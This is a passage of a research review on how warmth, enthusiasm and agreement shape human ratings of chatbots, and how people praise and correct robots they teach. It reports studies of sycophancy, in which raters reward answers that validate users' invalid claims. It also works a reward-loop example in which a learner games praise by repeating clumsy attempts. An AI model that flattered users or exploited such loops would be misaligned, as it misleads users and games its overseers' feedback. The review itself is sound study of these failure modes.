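An average near zero could result from some people enjoying praise and others finding it grating. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested whether participants differed consistently in how much weight they gave each feature. They found clear differences for length. The estimated difference was zero for validation phrases and indistinguishable from chance for positive sentiment. With a median of six conversations per participant, the study could easily have missed small differences, but the data show no sign of two large groups.

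The weight on positive sentiment seemed to vary between conversations almost as much as the weight on length did, so the same person may welcome cheerfulness in one conversation and not in another. This would fit ordinary experience, since few people want a cheerful reply about a funeral, but the study did not identify which conversations favoured a positive tone.

People's stated preferences may be a poor predictor of which answers they rate highly. Before their conversations, PRISM participants rated how important seven qualities were to them, including factual accuracy, creativity and safety. These ratings did little to predict which features of a text they rewarded. When a participant rated a quality one standard deviation more important, the weight on the matching text feature rose by only 0.09 points on average, which was not statistically significant.

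Still, participants gave higher ratings to models that other people had perceived as strong on the qualities the participants said they cared about. They seem to have known which qualities they wanted but not which concrete features made an answer seem to have them. For example, longer answers struck them as more factual and informative. Specific requests were more revealing than general priorities, since participants who asked for shorter answers in their written comments did give length less weight.

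The seven qualities did not include warmth or length. Given these results, a survey asking whether people want a friendly assistant might not predict how they would vote on friendly answers. A complaint about a particular gushing reply would probably be better evidence.

### Enthusiasm in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public website, shows users two answers to their own question from unnamed models and asks which is better. Its leaderboard uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but gives each model a single strength score instead of scoring each answer. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the organization then behind the site, reported that the ranking changed once the team controlled for length and formatting. The method adds the style of the two answers to the comparison:

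$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[(\beta_A - \beta_B) + \gamma \cdot z]}}$$

In this formula, $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $z$ describes how their answers differ in style, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly each kind of difference is associated with votes. The site's operator, now called Arena, estimates the strengths and $\gamma$ together from the votes. A model whose wins mostly come from long, well-formatted answers gets a lower strength score than it would without the style adjustment.

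In April 2025, the team added tone to the regression in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues). They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the answers by tone into five levels, from very negative (angry or sarcastic) to very positive (extremely enthusiastic and cheerful). They told it to ignore the user's messages and any good or bad news in the content. They also counted emojis, then fitted the regression twice, with and without length and formatting.

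| Feature | Coefficient with length and formatting included | Coefficient with only tone and emojis |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.238 | – |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Emoji count | −0.004 | −0.005 |

Voters favoured positive answers over neutral ones whether or not the regression controlled for length and formatting. But adding those controls shrank the gap between very positive and neutral answers from 0.088 to 0.054. More than a third of the apparent preference for enthusiasm is therefore associated with the tendency of enthusiastic answers to be longer or more heavily formatted. Emojis, another sign of cheerfulness, didn't help an answer win votes.

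With all of these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, whose style was more subdued, rose. The change reflects length and formatting as well as tone, so it doesn't show how much enthusiasm alone had raised the first two models' rankings.

The preference looks stronger in the raw results, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. But these figures don't adjust for model quality, and better models may also have given more cheerful answers. Chen, Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that even the regression can't rule out that a model's best answers are also its most enthusiastic.

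Surprisingly, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. The team suspects that many of them were replies to requests such as "roast me", where the user wanted an insult. Choosing a good insult in that context doesn't show that a rater likes hostility in general. Some votes for enthusiastic answers may likewise come from people who asked for a pep talk or a birthday message.

In both the Arena and PRISM analyses, tone matters much less than length, but the results differ on whether it has a noticeable effect. One possible reason is that one analysis used Gemini to assess each answer's tone, whereas Chen, Zheng and Zhu used lists of words. Another is that the models studied were more than a year apart. Chen, Chiang and colleagues began their project because newer models had become more emotionally expressive.

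### Is it the warmth or the agreement?

Neither analysis measured whether the answers agreed with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* did, in its analysis of HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 marked features of each answer, including how friendly, empathetic, polite, optimistic, motivating and authoritative it was, and how well it matched the user's beliefs. The researchers estimated the effect of each feature with the others held constant, so the estimate for friendliness doesn't include the effect of matching the user's beliefs.

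No single feature, including friendliness or empathy, changed the chance that raters in these data would choose an answer by more than about six percentage points. A change of that size would turn an even split into 56 to 44, which is half the Bradley-Terry gap in the tablet example. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of a rater's choice, though authoritativeness sometimes ranked above it when the researchers varied their analysis. Truthfulness also made raters more likely to choose an answer. However, GPT-4 had to distinguish between closely related qualities, and if it confused friendliness with agreement, the estimates for both would be inaccurate.

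An experiment can separate warmth from agreement more cleanly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 804 people one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Participants imagined themselves as the poster and read an AI reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong, in either a machine-like or a friendly tone. The researchers made the friendly versions by having GPT-4o rewrite each reply in the tone of a close friend without changing its content.

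Agreement raised participants' quality ratings of the reply by about 0.64 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers report no significant effect of the friendly style on these ratings.

Style affected moral trust, meaning whether people see the AI as truthful, considerate and well-meaning. The estimates suggest that a friendly tone increased this trust when the AI told people they were wrong, but not when it took their side. Warmth may matter most when the message is unwelcome. If so, raters would reject a gentle correction less often than a blunt one, and their preference for warmth could make honest answers more competitive.

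In a second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those with an agreeable chatbot rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again than those with a disagreeable one. The agreeable chatbot's users also became less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, so the higher ratings did not obviously reflect better advice. Cheng and colleagues (2026) later published the work in *Science* with three experiments and 2,405 participants.

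Agreement probably has a smaller advantage in everyday use than it did in the second experiment. Cheng and colleagues instructed the disagreeable chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so each participant received either approval or condemnation. A chatbot that sympathized with the user but also raised the other person's side might have earned ratings close to those of the agreeable one.

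Warmth and sycophancy are hard to separate in practice. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training a model to be warmer can also make it more sycophantic. When raters choose the friendlier of two ordinary answers, they may therefore often be choosing the more agreeable one too.

### Different raters, tasks and countries

The preference for agreement also depends on where the ratings come from. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate how much answers agreed with the user, which is different from how friendly they were. The seven-step scale ran from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly validating it. The researchers then checked whether the answers people preferred scored higher than the alternatives.

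In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more validating than the rejected one in 35.5% of comparisons and less validating in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. In the rest, the two were equally validating. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which researchers built to study differences in values, using annotators from five countries.

Much of this preference was reasonable, since raters were right to prefer agreement when users made valid factual claims. The gap in those cases was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. When users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, Chatbot Arena voters still favoured validation by 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, while Community Alignment annotators slightly disfavoured it, by 2.3 points.

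As the consequences of a user's claim became more serious, the preference for validation roughly doubled in Chatbot Arena, from 7.8 to 16.3 points, but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF. Chatbot Arena voters ask their own questions, whereas the HH-RLHF crowdworkers judged answers as if they had written the requests. People may be more easily flattered about their own lives, but the results could also reflect the different questions and models in the two datasets.

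The same problem makes it hard to draw conclusions about culture. Community Alignment has the most deliberately international group of annotators, and they show the weakest preference for validation. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that these annotators may also have paid more attention to values than a casual voter would. To isolate the effect of culture, researchers would need to give people in several countries the same instructions and pairs of answers, with warmth and agreement varied separately.

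### Spoken answers

A spoken answer adds prosody, which is the pitch, loudness, rhythm and timing of speech. In Nisbett and Wilson's follow-up, students who watched with the sound off saw almost no difference in the appearance and mannerisms of the warm and cold instructor, so whatever had affected ratings of those traits in the main experiment must have come through the audio.

But the audio carried his words as well as his voice, and the words alone might have made students dislike him. The original Dr Fox study can't separate the effect of delivery from that of the script either, because no comparison group heard the same lecture in a flat voice. To find out how prosody affects ratings, researchers would need to record one answer in several voices, keep the wording and speed the same, and ask listeners about its accuracy and usefulness as well as how much they liked it.

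## How do people use praise and tone of voice when they teach robots?

People also convey tone when they give feedback. Clicking on the better of two answers hides most of it, but someone teaching a robot in person can say "good" warmly or flatly, and can say it before the robot has finished moving. Roboticists have studied this kind of teaching for over two decades, partly because they hoped ordinary people could train robots without learning to program them. In their experiments, people use feedback to encourage, warn and steer a learner as well as to score what it has just done. An algorithm that treats every signal as a score will therefore misinterpret some of them.

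### Praise and scolding without the words

Kismet was an expressive robot at MIT with movable ears, eyebrows and lips and an infant-like look. *Recognition of Affective Communicative Intent in Robot-Directed Speech* (Breazeal and Aryananda, 2002) describes a system that used prosody alone, ignoring the words, to tell whether a speaker was praising Kismet, forbidding something, calling for its attention or comforting it.

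The idea came from research on how mothers talk to babies before they understand language. In several languages, mothers tend to praise with a pitch that rises and falls steeply, and to forbid in low, loud, clipped bursts. Their calls for attention often rise in pitch, while soothing speech is quiet and glides downwards. Kismet's system first separated quiet speech from loud. Among the loud utterances, it identified prohibitions by their pitch and by how much their energy varied, then used the steep rise and fall to distinguish praise from calls for attention.

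Two women who often worked with Kismet supplied 726 recordings for training. The system then sorted 371 new utterances from the same women into five categories, including neutral speech, with 82% accuracy. It recognized 78 of 80 prohibitions, but labelled 21 of 77 calls for attention as praise.

Five other women then spoke to Kismet in English, Russian, French, German or Indonesian. The system recognized 20 of the 23 prohibitions that an independent listener had rated as strong, but only 6 of the 20 weak ones. It recognized even less of the weak praise, 1 example in 14, and labelled most of the rest as neutral. The robot's name made calls for attention harder to recognize, because the women often said "Kismet" with the same rise and fall as praise. But the system never confused praise with prohibition in either group.

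A machine can therefore detect from tone of voice whether a speaker approves, provided the speaker exaggerates. These speakers had reason to exaggerate because the researchers had asked them to express each intention and Kismet's looks encouraged baby talk. Kismet didn't learn a task from their feedback, which only changed its simulated emotions and behaviour.

The women repeated themselves, sometimes louder or at a different pitch, until Kismet's face or posture showed the reaction they wanted. So their emphasis depended partly on whether their last attempt seemed to have worked, not only on how strongly they approved. Several also said they felt "terrible" or "guilty" after successfully scolding Kismet, which might lead a teacher to criticize less.

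Kim and Scassellati (2007), in *Learning to refine behavior using prosodic feedback*, used tone of voice to train a humanoid robot, Nico, to wave. Nico tried waves of different sizes and speeds, and a classifier used 15 features of prosody to sort the tutor's remarks into approval and disapproval. Over repeated trials, Nico learned which of nine waves the tutor wanted. The researchers trained the classifier on the voice of the experiment's only tutor, so the experiment shows that the method can work but not how well it would work with an unfamiliar voice.

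### Comments that come too early

In *How people talk when teaching a robot* (Kim, Leyzberg and colleagues, 2008), people taught a robotic dinosaur which toy buildings to knock down. They had no script, and they spontaneously spoke to it with intense emotion. Their comments varied with how well the dinosaur had done so far, and they didn't wait for it to finish an action before speaking. Kim and colleagues divide the comments into direction before an action, guidance as the dinosaur signals what it is about to do, and feedback afterwards.

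Timing matters because a learning algorithm has to attach each "good" or "no" to a particular action. Suppose the dinosaur knocks down the right building and then turns towards a wrong one, and its teacher shouts "no!" An algorithm that always applies feedback to the last completed action will penalize the dinosaur for knocking down the right building.

*Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* similarly notes that people scold children and dogs for what they seem about to do. The researchers changed their training method to accept feedback on intended actions as well as past ones, so that a robot could learn to avoid a disaster without first causing it.

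### Teaching Sophie to bake a cake

People also use feedback to convey more than a score when they can't speak to the robot. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a video game, to bake a cake. Sophie had to mix flour and eggs in a bowl with a spoon, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt with an automatic penalty.

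Participants could send Sophie only rewards between −1 and 1, not instructions. At any time, they could drag the mouse up for a green, positive message or down for a red, negative one. If they clicked on an object first, the message was supposed to be about that object. They earned between $5 and $10 depending on how well Sophie baked without help at the end. All but one taught Sophie the task.

Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of how much reward will eventually follow from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each action, it updates the estimate:

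$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new situation, and the term with "max" is the estimated value of the best action available there. The learning rate $\alpha$, which was 0.3, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new information. The discount factor $\gamma$, which was 0.75, sets how much weight future rewards get, so a reward one step away counts for three quarters of its value and a reward two steps away counts for a little over half.

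The formula treats $r$ as an evaluation of Sophie's last action. Many participants also used rewards to suggest what Sophie should do next, although their instructions described the messages as feedback. Fifteen of the 18 sent rewards about the bowl or tray while it sat empty on the shelf. Thomaz and colleagues interpret these rewards as hints to pick it up, since Sophie had not achieved anything with it that would merit a reward. For eight participants, fewer than half of the rewards about particular objects were about the one Sophie had last used.

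The algorithm ignored which object people clicked on. Many participants noticed that clicking on specific objects "didn't seem to work" and gradually stopped. But they sent more rewards overall as the session went on, though the researchers had expected them to tire of it. In interviews, participants said they gave more feedback once they realized it was helping even when Sophie didn't react immediately.

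The rewards were also mostly positive, at an average of 69.8% per participant. Sophie's improvement can't fully explain this, because most participants already gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly.

### Why was there so much praise?

Thomaz and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may have encouraged Sophie as they would a child, either because criticism felt unkind or because they thought praise worked better. In interviews, several said they believed Sophie would learn better from positive feedback. Alternatively, they may have given up on criticism because it seemed to have no effect. A Q-learning agent doesn't visibly react to a bad score, so participants could have thought Sophie was ignoring them.

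The study's other findings suggest a third possibility, that some of the extra positive rewards were hints rather than praise. Participants may have rewarded the empty bowl to draw attention to it. They may also have judged early steps generously, since picking up the bowl is a sensible start even if the agent then puts the eggs in the oven.

A follow-up experiment let people reward Sophie personally, separately from the state of the kitchen, so that they could distinguish "that was good" from "you're doing well". According to a summary by MacQuarrie (2012), this evened out the numbers of positive and negative rewards. That supports the first explanation, since people would have less need to put encouragement into the task score if they could express it elsewhere. Developers could similarly try separate rating scales for chatbots.

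Another follow-up tested what happened when criticism had a visible effect. Thomaz (2006) explains in *Socially Guided Machine Learning* that praise has the fairly simple meaning that the last action was good. Criticism can mean both that the last action was bad and that the learner should now correct it. So the new version of Sophie reversed its last action after a clearly negative reward whenever it could. For example, if it had just picked up the spoon, it put the spoon down again.

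The experiment had 97 online players, some teaching the original version and some the new one:

| Average during training | Original Sophie | Sophie with undo |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 6.94 | 4.37 |
| Failed attempts before the first success | 6.40 | 3.87 |
| Actions before the first success | 209 | 165 |
| Total actions | 256 | 224 |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the difference in total actions was not. The results show that criticism contains useful information about what to do next. They are less useful for explaining why people give so much praise, because they measure how well Sophie learned, not how the players divided their rewards.

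The hints were useful too. In a second paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal report that Sophie learned significantly better when people had a separate way to point at an object for the next action. According to MacQuarrie, Sophie then needed 39% fewer actions to learn the task.

In a more recent experiment, the learner responded quickly to criticism. In *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (Knierim, Jain and colleagues, 2024), 14 people taught what they thought was a computer agent to collect a nut and take it to a squirrel while avoiding three bombs. The teachers could say only "yes" and "no". Another person was actually controlling the agent, and could hear the teacher but didn't know where the nut, squirrel or bombs were.

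As a group, the 14 teachers said "yes" significantly more often than "no", though the difference was significant for only five of them individually. This suggests that learners ignoring criticism isn't the only reason people favour praise. But a person who follows a teacher's hints will make many correct moves, so some of the extra praise was probably deserved.

Thumbs-up buttons on chatbots may have the same problem as Sophie's slider. Users can press the same button to mean "this is correct", "thanks for trying" or "goodbye", and when Meta's users gave hearts to end a chat pleasantly, they were at least partly saying goodbye. Having raters compare two answers offers some protection. If a rater is equally generous to both, the generosity cancels out, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between the two scores. It doesn't cancel out if the rater is kinder to one kind of answer,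 such as answers that seem to show effort.

### How "good try" can teach a loop

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the rule for giving rewards stays fixed, so the same action in the same situation should earn the same reward on average, no matter how many attempts the learner has made or how they went. But Kim and colleagues found that what the dinosaur's teachers said depended on how it had performed so far. It makes sense for human teachers to encourage a clumsy first attempt, but probably not the tenth identical one.

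Suppose a robot is learning to put a book on a shelf. It can place the book properly, which earns 1 point and ends the lesson. Or it can make a clumsy attempt, and its teacher says "good try!", which is worth 0.6 points. It then has to step back to where it started, and the teacher says a mild "oh well", which is worth −0.2 points.

With Sophie's discount factor of 0.75, one round of trying and stepping back is worth $0.6 - 0.75 \times 0.2 = 0.45$ points. The next round starts two steps later, so it counts for $0.75^2 = 0.5625$ as much, and so on. If the robot keeps trying forever, the total is:

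$$\frac{0.45}{1 - 0.5625} \approx 1.03$$

The loop is worth slightly more than the 1 point for finishing. A robot that maximizes its total reward would therefore learn to fumble with the book indefinitely, even though the teacher gave the highest single reward for the right action. With a discount factor of 0.9, which gives more weight to future rewards, the loop would be worth about 2.2 points.

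A general habit of being positive has a similar effect. If a teacher adds 0.2 points to every reward out of kindness, a robot that finishes in one step gets the bonus once, while a robot that never finishes gets it at every step, which adds up to 0.8 points at Sophie's discount factor. The bonus therefore favours longer lessons, even though it is the same for every action.

A real teacher would probably notice the loop and become less enthusiastic. If the reward for a clumsy attempt fell to 0.3 points, the loop would be worth about 0.34, and finishing would be the better choice again. But the teacher would then be giving a different reward for the same action in the same situation. Q-learning can adapt to this change, but only gradually, because each update moves the old estimate just part of the way toward the new one. A system that had learned a fixed reward from the early lessons alone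 would keep overvaluing "good try".

The loop appears because the robot tries to accumulate praise, while the teacher may have meant the praise as information. If so, "good try" means the learner is on the right track, and hearing it a hundred times adds little to hearing it once. A learner that worked out what the teacher wanted would put the book on the shelf and stop.

Psychologists have used loops like this to test whether people mean rewards as incentives or as communication. Someone offering incentives should avoid creating a loop with a positive total reward, since a reward-seeking learner will exploit it. Someone using rewards to communicate might praise each step in the right direction without considering the total. People in these experiments mostly did the latter. Rewarding Sophie's empty bowl also makes more sense as communication, because a bowl on a shelf isn't behaviour that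 anyone would want to reinforce.

Language models usually don't have quite the same problem, because in the basic form of RLHF the reward model scores a complete answer once, so the language model can't earn the same praise again by repeating a step. But the reward model can still learn to reward things that raters favoured only to be encouraging.

### Algorithms designed for human teachers

Some training methods, such as TAMER, avoid the loop by not adding up future praise. TAMER, which Brad Knox developed during his PhD at the University of Texas at Austin, learns to predict what feedback a person will give for each action, then chooses the action with the highest prediction. In the book example, the robot predicts 1 point for placing the book and 0.6 for a clumsy attempt, so it places the book. The number of times it could hear "good try" if it kept making clumsy attempts doesn't affect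 its choice.

MIT Media Lab's *Training a Robot using Positive and Negative Reinforcement* describes how people used TAMER to teach Nexi, a humanoid robot, to follow someone, keep a conversational distance and look away. They gave positive and negative feedback while Nexi moved. *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* presents the work as the first demonstration that this kind of feedback can teach a robot several behaviours without changes to the algorithm.

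TAMER handles the timing of rewards better than their meaning. If a teacher says a delighted "great try!" after a good attempt and a flat "yes" after a finished job, and the system scores delight more highly, TAMER will choose the attempt over finishing the job.

Another algorithm, COACH (short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), is designed for teachers whose standards rise as the learner improves. It treats feedback as a judgement of whether an action was better or worse than what the learner usually does. In reinforcement learning, this difference is called the advantage:

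$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the reward the learner can expect if it carries on as usual from situation $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is what it can expect if it takes action $a$ first. When the robot usually stands still, a clumsy attempt with the book is an improvement and deserves praise. Once the robot usually places the book correctly, the same attempt is worse than usual. COACH is therefore designed for praise that fades as the robot improves, whereas Q-learning would treat the change as inconsistency. But COACH depends on teachers praising improvement, and it cannot distinguish that praise from praise given only out of kindness.

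### Does louder praise mean a better action?

If people praise good actions more emphatically, an algorithm could learn faster by using the strength of their voices as well as their words. Knierim and colleagues tested this with the recordings from the squirrel game. They trained one version of TAMER on the words "yes" and "no" alone, and another that also used loudness, energy and pitch relative to each teacher's normal voice. The version with vocal features chose the best action more often for three of the four teachers whose data they used, but the average improvement across all four was not statistically significant.

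In a second study, one person played three Atari games while saying "yes" and "no". A higher-pitched "yes" tended to come with larger point gains around that moment, although the link was weak in Ms. Pac-Man. A higher-pitched "no" tended to come with lower scores. The researchers used the recordings to help train a reward model, and the resulting agents scored higher in all three games. In Space Invaders, the average rose from 1,235 to 1,781. However, the new training signal used the words as well as the pitch, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from prosody.

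The squirrel game results are less encouraging about how consistently people use their voices. Thirteen of the 14 teachers said "no" more loudly than "yes", so an algorithm that treated louder feedback as stronger would give criticism extra weight. That might accidentally offset some of the effect of the larger number of positive comments.

Loudness was also a weak indicator of how good or bad a particular move was. Knierim and colleagues compared the loudness of each comment with the move's advantage, measured against the best possible play. They found a statistically significant link for only three of the 14 teachers, and none across the group. One of those three teachers tended to say "yes" more emphatically after poorer moves and "no" more emphatically after better ones, so an algorithm that treated emphasis as strength of approval would have given the most weight to some of that teacher's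 least accurate feedback.

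## Does an expressive robot get different teaching?

A learner's manner can change how people teach it, even when its performance stays the same. The women who spoke to Kismet kept repeating themselves until its face or posture changed. In *Robots that express emotion elicit better human teaching*, Leyzberg, Avrunin and colleagues (2011) tested this influence by scripting a robot's performance in advance and varying only what it said.

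### The same dancing with different remarks

Participants taught the robot several dances by performing them, following instructions on a screen behind the robot. The robot faced them and appeared to copy. After each demonstration, the robot received an accuracy score, and the participant decided whether to demonstrate that dance again. Leyzberg and colleagues had set the robot's movements and scores beforehand, so it danced equally well for everyone, regardless of how they taught it.

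The groups differed only in how the robot responded to its scores. One group heard emotional remarks that suited the score, another heard emotional remarks that often didn't, and a third heard apathetic ones. On average, people who heard the suitable remarks demonstrated the dances significantly more often and significantly more accurately than people in the other two groups.

Emotion alone can't explain this result, because the robot with the unsuitable remarks was emotional too. People may try harder for a learner that seems to care how it is doing. They may also lose interest in one that sounds bored or reacts strangely. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it had no robot that kept quiet. The difference in accuracy may also come partly from practice, since someone who performs a dance four times will probably get better at it.

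In this case, the robot's manner led its teachers to give more demonstrations, and more accurate ones, which would presumably have helped a robot that actually learned by imitation. So a learner's manner can affect its training data without making the data worse.

### A robot that asked for what it needed

In de Greeff and Belpaeme (2015), *Why Robots Should Be Social*, the robot did learn. LightHead, a robot with a childlike animated face projected onto a mask, played 50 rounds of a guessing game with each participant. In each round, a touchscreen showed three animals. The participant silently picked one and tapped its category, such as "mammal", and the robot guessed which one it was.

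The robot started without knowing any of the seven categories. It stored the strength of the link between each word and each of its concepts as a number from 0 to 1. After a correct guess, it strengthened the link it had used by 0.1 and added the animal's features to the concept. After a wrong guess, it weakened the link by 0.1 and either adjusted a concept to fit the right animal or created a new one.

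For 19 of the 38 participants whose data the researchers analysed, but not for the other 19, the robot also signalled a preference for what to learn. Before the participant chose, the robot looked at one of the animals and said something like "This one looks interesting." It always picked the animal least like those it had already learned. Both versions of the robot talked and showed joy after correct guesses and sadness after wrong ones, so the experiment tested the effect of the signal, not of the emotion.

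The robot guessed correctly 62.6% of the time with the signal and 56.6% without it. Random guessing would be correct about a third of the time. The difference was statistically significant, and at 0.72 standard deviations it was fairly large, because the robot's scores varied little from one teacher to another.

Participants chose the animal the robot wanted 56.3% of the time, well above the 33% expected by chance. This changed the mix of examples it received:

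| Category | Share of the animals in the dataset | Share of lessons without the signal | Share of lessons with the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals | 40% | 33.0% | 27.5% |
| Birds | 20% | 20.6% | 17.6% |
| Fish | 13% | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| Invertebrates | 10% | 7.5% | 7.3% |
| Insects | 8% | 9.9% | 13.7% |
| Reptiles | 5% | 8.4% | 8.1% |
| Amphibians | 4% | 5.7% | 5.9% |

Even without the signal, participants taught fewer mammals than they would have by choosing at random. The signal led them to teach significantly fewer mammals still, and more fish and insects.

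It is less clear that the robot learned better because participants followed its signal. Among the 19 participants who received the signal, those who followed it more often had robots that learned hardly any better (correlation 0.09). Participants also did what the robot wanted only a little over half the time, yet the overall gain was about as large as in earlier simulations where the teacher always did. With so few people, both results could be due to chance.

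The signal changed people's teaching more clearly than their opinions of the robot. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on a questionnaire that asked, among other things, how natural and smart the robot seemed. Only 4 of the 19 participants who saw the signal mentioned the robot's preferences when explaining their choices. Some of the others may have followed the signal without realizing it, though they may also have had their own reasons for picking an unfamiliar animal.

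De Greeff and Belpaeme also report that the signal significantly improved the robot's learning when women taught it, but not when men did. Women who saw the signal judged the robot smarter and more natural than women who didn't. However, each group had only 8 to 11 people, and the researchers have no tested explanation for the gender difference. The finding would need a larger replication before being used to design robots.

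### Emotions that made no difference

*The Role of Simulated Emotions in Reinforcement Learning* (Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens, 2023), a study at Delft University of Technology, found that a robot's emotions had almost no effect. In the study, 61 adults taught colour words to Nao, a humanoid robot. Nao asked which colour its eyes should be, the participant named red, green or blue, and Nao tried a colour and asked whether it was right. One version of Nao showed no emotion. Another expressed joy, distress, hope and fear through poses and short phrases such as "Hooray". A third did the same and also explained its hopes and fears, for example by saying it hoped for a particular colour.

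These emotions came from Nao's learning algorithm, a variant of Q-learning called SARSA. The algorithm learns from the temporal difference, which is the gap between how well an action turned out and how well the algorithm had predicted it would. Nao expressed joy when the gap was above 0.2 and distress when it was below −0.2. Hope and fear worked the same way, but with the gap predicted for Nao's next move.

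For example, suppose that a correct colour is worth 1 point and there are no later rewards. If Nao expects 0.3 points, a success exceeds its expectation by 0.7, and it says "Hooray". Once it has learned to expect 0.9 points, the gap is 0.1 and it doesn't express joy. Its emotions therefore fade as it masters the task, which could in principle show a teacher which lessons it still needs.

The emotions had no significant effect on how many rounds Nao needed, which colours people chose or how they reacted to its mistakes. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant difference between versions was that people found the emotional robot more novel (an average of 3.69 on a five-point scale) than the unemotional one (3.24).

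Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens think the task was too simple. People could easily keep track of what Nao had learned, and its fear of green gave them no reason to teach differently, because they still had to teach it green. People also controlled every choice of colour, so they never had to step in when Nao looked worried. LightHead's signal, in contrast, gave people a specific suggestion about what to teach next.

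The dance experiment fits this explanation less well, since an emotional remark about a score gives no information about how to dance. But participants in that experiment could decide how many demonstrations to give and how carefully to perform them. Nao's lesson ended once it had learned the colours, so a motivated teacher had little opportunity to do more.

The researchers conclude that emotional displays neither help nor hurt on simple tasks, but their data don't support a claim that strong. With about 20 people per version, a comparison between two versions would miss an effect of 0.72 standard deviations roughly 40% of the time. The study also can't show whether Nao's emotions made people more lenient, because the researchers programmed the rewards in advance to prevent misunderstandings, so teachers could not give Nao a better score than it deserved.

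### Looking like a good student

A robot's movements can affect how capable it seems. *Effects of Gaze and Arm Motion Kinesics on a Humanoid's Perceived Confidence* (Aliasghari, Ghafurian and colleagues, 2021) reports an online experiment in which 167 people judged a robot practising a physical task. The researchers varied where the robot looked and how quickly and smoothly its arm moved. The robot seemed more eager to learn when it divided its gaze between the teacher and the task. Its arm movements affected how confident, eager and attentive it seemed.

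In *Impact of nonverbal robot behaviour on human teachers' perceptions*, the researchers asked participants only to imagine having taught the robot. The researchers also tested different kinds of pauses and asked about other qualities, such as calmness and proficiency. In a thesis on the same experiment, *Exploring Human Teachers' Interpretations of Trainee Robots' Nonverbal Behaviour and Errors*, Aliasghari (2021) concludes that designers can make a robot appear more or less confident and proficient by adjusting its gaze and movements.

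This resembles the confidence heuristic, but the experiment doesn't show that people who think a robot is proficient because its arm moves smoothly would mark a failed task as a success.

Another experiment tested how a robot's speech affects people's reactions to its mistakes. In *How Do Different Modes of Verbal Expressiveness of a Student Robot* (2021), 176 people remotely showed a robot their preferences in a series of food preparation tasks. The robot either stayed silent, talked but ignored any error, or talked and, after an error, acknowledged it, apologized and gave a reason.

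When the robot made an error in the last practice round, people were more willing to use it in future if it talked than if it stayed silent. This was true even of the talking version that ignored its error, so the benefit didn't depend on an apology or explanation. But when the robot made no error at the end, people preferred the silent one. Talking may have distracted people from a mistake or made the robot seem more forgivable, and it may have annoyed them when there was no mistake.

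Performance still mattered a good deal. In another of Aliasghari's experiments, 139 people taught robots that improved with practice. Their opinions of the robots rose as performance improved, and larger errors damaged their trust more than smaller ones. Even a small error could significantly reduce trust in a robot that had been improving.

### Politeness to a computer

People can respond socially to a machine without a face or body. Reeves and Nass (1996) give the example of an author who phones a reader to ask if they liked the book. The reader will probably be more positive than if a stranger had called. Reeves and Nass argue that people do the same with computers, giving a computer better reviews when it asks about its own performance.

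Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are people polite to computers?*, tested this in two studies. In the first, 30 people completed a task with a text-based computer and then evaluated it on the same computer, on an identical one or on paper. Those who answered on the same computer evaluated it more positively.

The two main sources of chatbot ratings differ in a similar way. A user who taps thumbs-up under a reply is giving feedback to the "same computer" that wrote it, whereas a paid rater usually judges answers in a separate program. Politeness could therefore make user feedback more generous than paid ratings. The same politeness would also favour warm answers if people were more polite to a chatbot that had just been kind to them.

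### Flattery from a computer

For *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people play a guessing game with a computer. Each participant thought of an animal, and the computer tried to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. Some participants received praise they believed was sincere, others praise they knew was unrelated to their performance, and the rest plain comments.

The participants who knew the praise was meaningless still felt better than those who received plain comments. They also thought they had done better and thought more highly of the computer. People who believed the praise responded similarly. If this applies to chatbots, telling raters that "great question" is an automatic phrase may not stop them from enjoying it.

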